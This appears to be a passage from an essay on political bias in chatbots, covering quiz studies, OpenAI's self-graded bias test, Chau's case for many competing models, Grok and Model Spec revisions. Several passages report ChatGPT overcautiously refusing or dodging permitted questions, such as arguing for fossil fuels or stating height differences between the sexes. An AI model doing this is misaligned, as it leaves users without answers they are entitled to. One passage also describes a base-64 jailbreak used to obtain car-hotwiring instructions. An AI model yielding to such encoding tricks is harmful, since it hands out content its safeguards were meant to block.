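### Quizzes and ordinary conversations

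Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions, which few people ask a chatbot. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested how much this matters, using the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. When they weren't told to choose an option, several models almost never chose one. Their answers usually stated that an AI has no opinions and then gave arguments for both sides.

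The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral to write freely about the same statements while still taking a clear position. On about one statement in three, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version now mostly disagreed. Most changes on economic questions were towards the right. Small changes in wording also moved GPT-3.5 by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's chart.

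Rozado replied that the "spinning arrow" kept pointing in much the same direction across models, quizzes and repeated attempts. Both claims can be right, because in tests by Röttger and colleagues the two models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, though their exact positions moved a great deal. The tests are therefore more reliable for the direction of a slant than for its size. Faulborn and colleagues likewise found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated GPT-3.5's slant compared with questions from the World Values Survey.

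In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) added three methods that use free text. One compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, another classified the models' policy recommendations, and the third measured how warmly the models wrote about 290 public figures. Chat models leaned left on all three. Base models, which had looked centrist on the quizzes, did too, but much less. This is some evidence that quizzes miss a mild slant in base models.

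A slant in a model's survey answers may still have little effect on users. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model and detected no change in opinion unless they had told the model to argue for one side. With that instruction, attitudes shifted by more than ten percentage points relative to the ordinary conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI published its own test, which has about 500 open-ended questions covering 100 topics in five political framings. On immigration, for example, the framings range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is "being invaded". Another model scores each answer for bias from 0 to 1, counting personal opinions, uneven coverage and unjustified refusals. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. It found little or no bias on neutral questions and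 moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal questions affecting the answers more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. The figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, nearly 1% of those could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct.

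The larger problem is that OpenAI was testing its own product. It wrote the questions, defined objectivity and graded the answers with GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested. It also said it wanted to use the evaluation to help train its models, and a model can improve on a test it trains for without improving as much elsewhere. The test left out answers that rely on web search. OpenAI's results are good evidence that the company can reduce the faults it chose to measure, but they don't show how an outside critic would rate the same answers.

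### Open models and political variety

Chau's optimism depended on open models, which anyone can download and retrain without a company's permission. He wrote that they were usually only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, but that this might not remain true. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the gap had narrowed to about three months, with China's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model and only public closed models included in the comparison.

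Cheap retraining by outsiders has so far not produced much political variety among the well-known models. On the voter survey, every model that Aldahoul and colleagues tested, including the open ones, came out on the Democratic side. Grok, the most conservative family on average, is a product of Elon Musk's company xAI and owes little to such retraining. Rozado also found the models' views fairly uniform in 2025, but expected that better open models and cheaper fine-tuning could change this. Surveys of prominent models cover what most people are likely to use, and would miss a retrained model with a small following.

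Chau had predicted part of this. He thought making an alternative model would be relatively easy, and that the "longer and bloodier" fight would be over which models schools, police departments and tax authorities used. He also thought cheap retraining would naturally favour pluralism, but that is more doubtful, because governments and large companies can retrain models cheaply too and already have the users. The clearest exception to the usual pattern in these studies is Qwen's preference for China, which appeared during training by one of China's largest companies.

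## Whether alignment means imposing values

People who call ChatGPT "woke" may mean that its answers favour the left, that OpenAI wanted them to, or that aligning any model (training it to behave as people intend) imposes somebody's values on its users. Each of these can be true without the others. ChatGPT could have picked up a slant that nobody wanted, which is what Albergotti thought explained the Trump poem. A company could try to build in a slant and fail. And a model that scored exactly in the middle on every political quiz would still behave as its maker had decided it should.

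Chau believed that ChatGPT leaned left, but he was less consistent about whether OpenAI intended it to. In UnHerd he blamed outside pressure for the filter and said OpenAI's employees did not want to censor anyone. In *Why it's easy to Brainwash ChatGPT* he called the filter and the values-targeted training "measures to politically bias ChatGPT" and wrote of humans trying to "cram down self-contradictory dogma on an AI". Both accounts can be true if OpenAI adopted its policies to stay out of trouble and accepted their political effect. Chau's evidence comes closer to supporting this milder charge than the charge that OpenAI wanted to spread an ideology.

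Chau objects to particular values, and to one company choosing them for everybody. He says that progressive ideology makes people and institutions worse. He does not argue in either piece that all alignment imposes values. He accepts some limits on what a model may write, and he thought that AI "in the right hands" could remove political bias from hiring. Andreessen, who equated AI safety with AI censorship, came closer to making that claim about all alignment.

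The general claim that every aligned model imposes values would have been awkward for Chau anyway, because it applies to a conservative model as much as to ChatGPT. A critic would then have to object to which values the company chose, who chose them, or whether users can go elsewhere. Chau's remedy addresses the last of these.

### Many models instead of one

Chau thought that cheap retraining favours "pluralism over totalitarianism and localism over uniformity". He expected the harder fight to be over the models that tax offices, schools, doctors and police used. People already fight over these institutions' policies and norms, so this would be a continuation of an old fight. Chau thought his side was bad at such fights, but hoped that with AI, initiative and being right would matter more than the ability to organise large numbers of opinionated people.

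Pluralism works less well in these institutions than for someone choosing a chatbot at home. A taxpayer can't choose the auditor's model, and a suspect can't choose the one the police use. Chau's preference for localism helps a little, since two school districts could pick different models and parents could compare them, but a national tax authority will probably use one model for everybody. Having more models to choose from doesn't settle which values such an institution should choose, or give the people affected a say.

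In September 2023, Chau described a more personal kind of pluralism to Jim Rutt, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 200*. He imagined busy voters describing their values to a model and asking which policies or candidates fitted them best. The model would be based on a set of values and data that the public could inspect. He also thought AI would help campaigners explain the same proposal to different audiences. They could present new housing to libertarians as a free market at work and to progressives as homes for the poor, though they would need to understand both groups to do it well.

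Rutt worried about what a society loses when everyone has a different source. He said that 67% of American households had watched one episode of the 1960s sitcom *The Beverly Hillbillies*, which gave people something to talk about at work. Chau replied that the country had suffered from too much consensus, and said that people reach different conclusions because different arguments have persuaded them. He disliked the recent kind of polarisation, in which the same two sides have the same quarrels more angrily, and hoped that people would come to differ over which issues mattered.

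This assumes that people will use a variety of models to find new arguments, but they might instead pick the model that agrees with them. The risk is especially high for Chau's imaginary voter, because a model that starts from the voter's stated values is unlikely to question them.

The hosts of the February 2023 podcast had more basic doubts. Moment of Zen's published rundown has the headings "Who cares if chatGPT is a little woke?", "OpenAI is just protecting themselves", "Why not compete with openAI directly?" and "Why pluralism instead of truthism?" The rundown lists topics and times but not Chau's answers, though his articles bear on all four headings.

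Whether a small slant matters depends on where people use the model. Chau was mainly worried about models doing paperwork for companies and government agencies, where a small slant could affect many decisions without persuading anyone. He did not estimate the size of that effect.

The suggestion that OpenAI was only protecting itself is close to Chau's own explanation, since he blamed discrimination law. That explanation makes the company look less ideological, but knowing that the motive was caution doesn't help a user who gets a slanted answer. Chau expected the main difficulty in competing with OpenAI to be getting institutions to adopt a rival model, not building one.

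"Truthism" presumably means building a model to tell the truth, regardless of the political implications. Such a model would address Chau's complaint that the filter suppresses true findings. But many political requests have no true answer. A poem praising Biden is neither true nor false, and statistics can't settle how much inequality a country should accept. Even on factual questions, somebody has to decide which sources to trust. Chau told Rutt that the *New York Times* is influential because of its style rather than because it has facts that others lack, so he would be unlikely to leave that decision to the established press.

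### Replies to the "woke AI" complaint

The replies below answer the wider complaint and don't name Chau. The forum post *OpenAI's bias 'correction' explained* names him but agrees with him.

OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had faults but denied wanting it to be slanted. Altman had already called its refusal to argue for fossil fuels "unintended". On 16 February 2023, the company published part of its guidelines for reviewers, which techyes' *Openai chatgpt woke criticism culture war rules* describes as an apparent response to right-wing critics. Bass (2023) reported the same day in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* that OpenAI was working to reduce "both glaring and subtle biases". OpenAI also planned to let users customise ChatGPT "up to limits defined by society", even where it strongly disagreed with the results, but would keep some limits, partly to avoid "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly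 amplify people's existing beliefs".

Soon afterwards Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told The Information that Musk and other critics had a point. "We made a mistake," he said, referring to OpenAI being too slow to let users customise the chatbot. He did not say that OpenAI had meant to favour the left, and he said its goal was an AI with no bias in any direction.

Customisation would allow some pluralism, because two people with different politics could get different behaviour from ChatGPT. But one company would still set the limits for both of them. "Society" cannot define those limits until someone decides what society thinks, and in practice OpenAI would decide that unless a legislature did so first.

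Other people doubted that the slant was deliberate. The blog post *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022) described the chatbot as "controversy minimizing", partly for commercial reasons and partly because its makers wanted to get on with their work. It also suggested that the bias might come from the training data. In The American Mind's *ChatGPT Isn't “Woke”* (2023), John-Clark Levin, who called himself a friendly critic of the right, agreed that ChatGPT had leaned left at launch. He found that by June 2023 it would write poems praising Trump and present both sides of almost any controversy, though it still sometimes picked Democratic positions, for instance on gun control, when users forced it to choose.

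Levin starts from the fact that a base model is trained on a great deal of abusive text, so the company then has to train it to avoid abuse. He argues that people on far-right forums show their commitment by breaking taboos, so slurs appear next to praise of Trump and links to ordinary conservative websites. The far left tends to express itself more cautiously. On his account, a model trained to avoid abuse will therefore learn to respond warily to mainstream conservative ideas, which often appear near slurs, but not to mainstream progressive ones.

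Levin's explanation extends Albergotti's account of the Trump poem from one man's name to a whole set of opinions. It explains more, including the quiz answers on taxes and immigration that Albergotti's account left out. It could also explain why models from different companies lean the same way, since they all learn from the internet and nearly all get some training against abuse. But Levin reports no experiment that tests it. His main evidence is ChatGPT's statement that it avoided Trump because people associated him with hate speech, and a chatbot's account of its training is unreliable.

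Levin is less convincing when he argues that the testers could not have passed progressive views on to the model because most of them were poorly paid Kenyan workers. OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups that resembled its InstructGPT contractors, and low pay doesn't stop people from having political preferences. Some of what Levin says also supports Chau. If training against toxicity causes the slant, a company's definition of toxicity matters a great deal, and Levin himself wants companies to define it openly and sensibly.

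People who worried about controlling advanced AI had a different reply in December 2022. They pointed out that OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous or offensive answers and had failed. Users could get instructions for hotwiring a car by writing the request in base 64, which encodes text as a string of letters and numbers. On this view, OpenAI's lack of control over ChatGPT was the alarming fact, and it was premature to argue about whose values to give it.

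That is a good reason not to treat a single bad answer as company policy, but it is a weaker defence against the charge of a general slant, because training can shift most of a model's answers and still leave exceptions that a determined user will find. The same critics also noticed that OpenAI's aims could conflict. ChatGPT avoided giving a plain answer to a question about differences in height between men and women, apparently because the question sounded as if it might be offensive. Chau had complained about models giving up true statements in this way to avoid causing offence.

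A similar objection followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's documentation treated the idea that marriage is between a man and a woman as a stereotype for the model to avoid. A critic who supported same-sex marriage replied that most marriages are between a man and a woman. The critic argued that training a model to conceal accurate information is dangerous because people will one day need honest answers from AI systems about whether more powerful ones are safe. The critic also feared that building Californian values into GPT-4 would push China and Musk to race to build the most widely used model. Chau welcomed competition between models with different values, but this critic thought such competition could leave less time to check whether each new model was safe.

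### Owners and governments as the ones who choose

Musk had been complaining about ChatGPT since December 2022, when he tweeted that training AI to be "woke—in other words, lie" was deadly. *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that by the following March he was recruiting researchers for a rival company. Perrigo thought Musk was confusing two problems, because chatbots state falsehoods for reasons that have little to do with efforts to make them less racist or sexist. Igor Babuschkin, a researcher Musk had approached, said the aim was better reasoning and factual accuracy, not a chatbot with fewer safety features. Perrigo does not mention Chau, and Musk's complaints began before Chau's article appeared.

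Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at Oxford, told Perrigo it was "ludicrous" to think that giving more people an AI they can't control would fix the dangers of uncontrolled AI. The objection also applies to Chau's pluralism, at least where the model is capable of serious harm. It is much weaker against a chatbot that merely has different opinions about taxes. Someone could want models with many political outlooks and still want every model to refuse to help build a bomb. Chau accepts limits on threats, which suggests he might agree.

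Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, became the best-known political alternative to ChatGPT. Ball and Hackemann (2026) report in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit* that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that Grok's tone soon changed. The changes apparently came from its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. Grok praised Hitler after one version of the prompt included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

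Ball and Hackemann also cite Grok's claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa as deliberate promotion of Musk's politics, although xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt. Either way, Grok was supposed to free users from OpenAI's values but made them dependent on a different owner's. Users could now choose between the two models, as Chau had asked, but each company kept control of its own.

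Governments can choose values too. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which made the critics' label part of official policy. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as one dogma that models should not favour. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

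The order applies to some of the institutions Chau had in mind, including the federal tax authority, but gives them all the same rule. Its second principle is also less neutral than its title suggests, because it singles out a dogma of the president's opponents. The order treats disclosure more even-handedly. A developer may include an ideological judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it, and a company can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. This is close to Chau's idea of models whose values the public can inspect.

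Ball and Hackemann treat American pressure on AI companies as part of a wider pattern. They argue that alignment methods are "dual-use", meaning the same technique can stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb or from discussing a massacre. China reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The training is ordinary fine-tuning with different examples, and only the choice of what to refuse makes it censorship.

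Ball and Hackemann call alignment misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it, but they do not conclude that all alignment is censorship. They want alignment research to continue, with outside audits and competition between models, because they think no single model will ever be completely neutral. Their position is much like Chau's pluralism, though they do not discuss him. They are less hopeful about retraining by outsiders, who have fewer resources and reach fewer people than the original developers. A government can also prevent pluralism by allowing only approved models, and a company may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere to avoid making a separate version for each country.

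### Whether a neutral model imposes values

OpenAI has responded by promising a model that doesn't push any view. In 2025, it revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* stated that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. In July of that year, *Intellectual freedom by design* promised objectivity by default and more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's tone and instructions, and said these controls would not change the facts.

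A rule like this still requires someone to make a value judgment about which questions deserve two sides. Levin's example is the Holocaust, since nobody sensible wants a model to treat whether it happened as an open question. Most people would also agree that a model should present several views on income tax. Other questions fall between these, and people disagree about whether they are really in dispute. A company that labels one of them "settled" or "controversial" helps one side.

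McKay writes in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* that the 2025 Spec treats refusing to discuss a topic as a kind of agenda. Solaiman and Dennison used nearly the same point in 2021 to justify giving their model positions on injustice, while OpenAI later used it to justify more open discussion. The point is compatible with both conclusions because it only rules out silence as a neutral option.

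OpenAI also defends its approach by appealing to values. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that models should follow instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it prefers not to do because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Those values are widely shared, but a government that cared more about social harmony would reject them.

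Even a neutral model imposes some values, but it imposes much less than a model that argues for one party. People who disagree about abortion or taxes can all accept a rule that gives each side a fair hearing. Leaving a model unaligned would not avoid imposing values, because a base model reflects whatever people happened to write online. Alignment always involves values, but that is a poor reason to treat all aligned models as equally partisan.

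The latest Model Spec relies even more on the user's wishes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

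Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases. This is a serious gap for political requests, because few people object to how a model handles the easy ones.

Faithfulness to intent works well for a person who wants help with an essay on gun control, since the model can help argue for or against it. It is less useful in the institutions Chau worried about, where the person giving the instructions is not the person affected. If a tax office uses the model to select people for audits, the model should follow the tax office's intent. The Spec protects the taxpayer through its rules on harm and care, under which the model should consider everyone affected and follow "relevant social and professional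 norms". OpenAI wrote those rules, and the tax office and the taxpayer may disagree about which norms are relevant.
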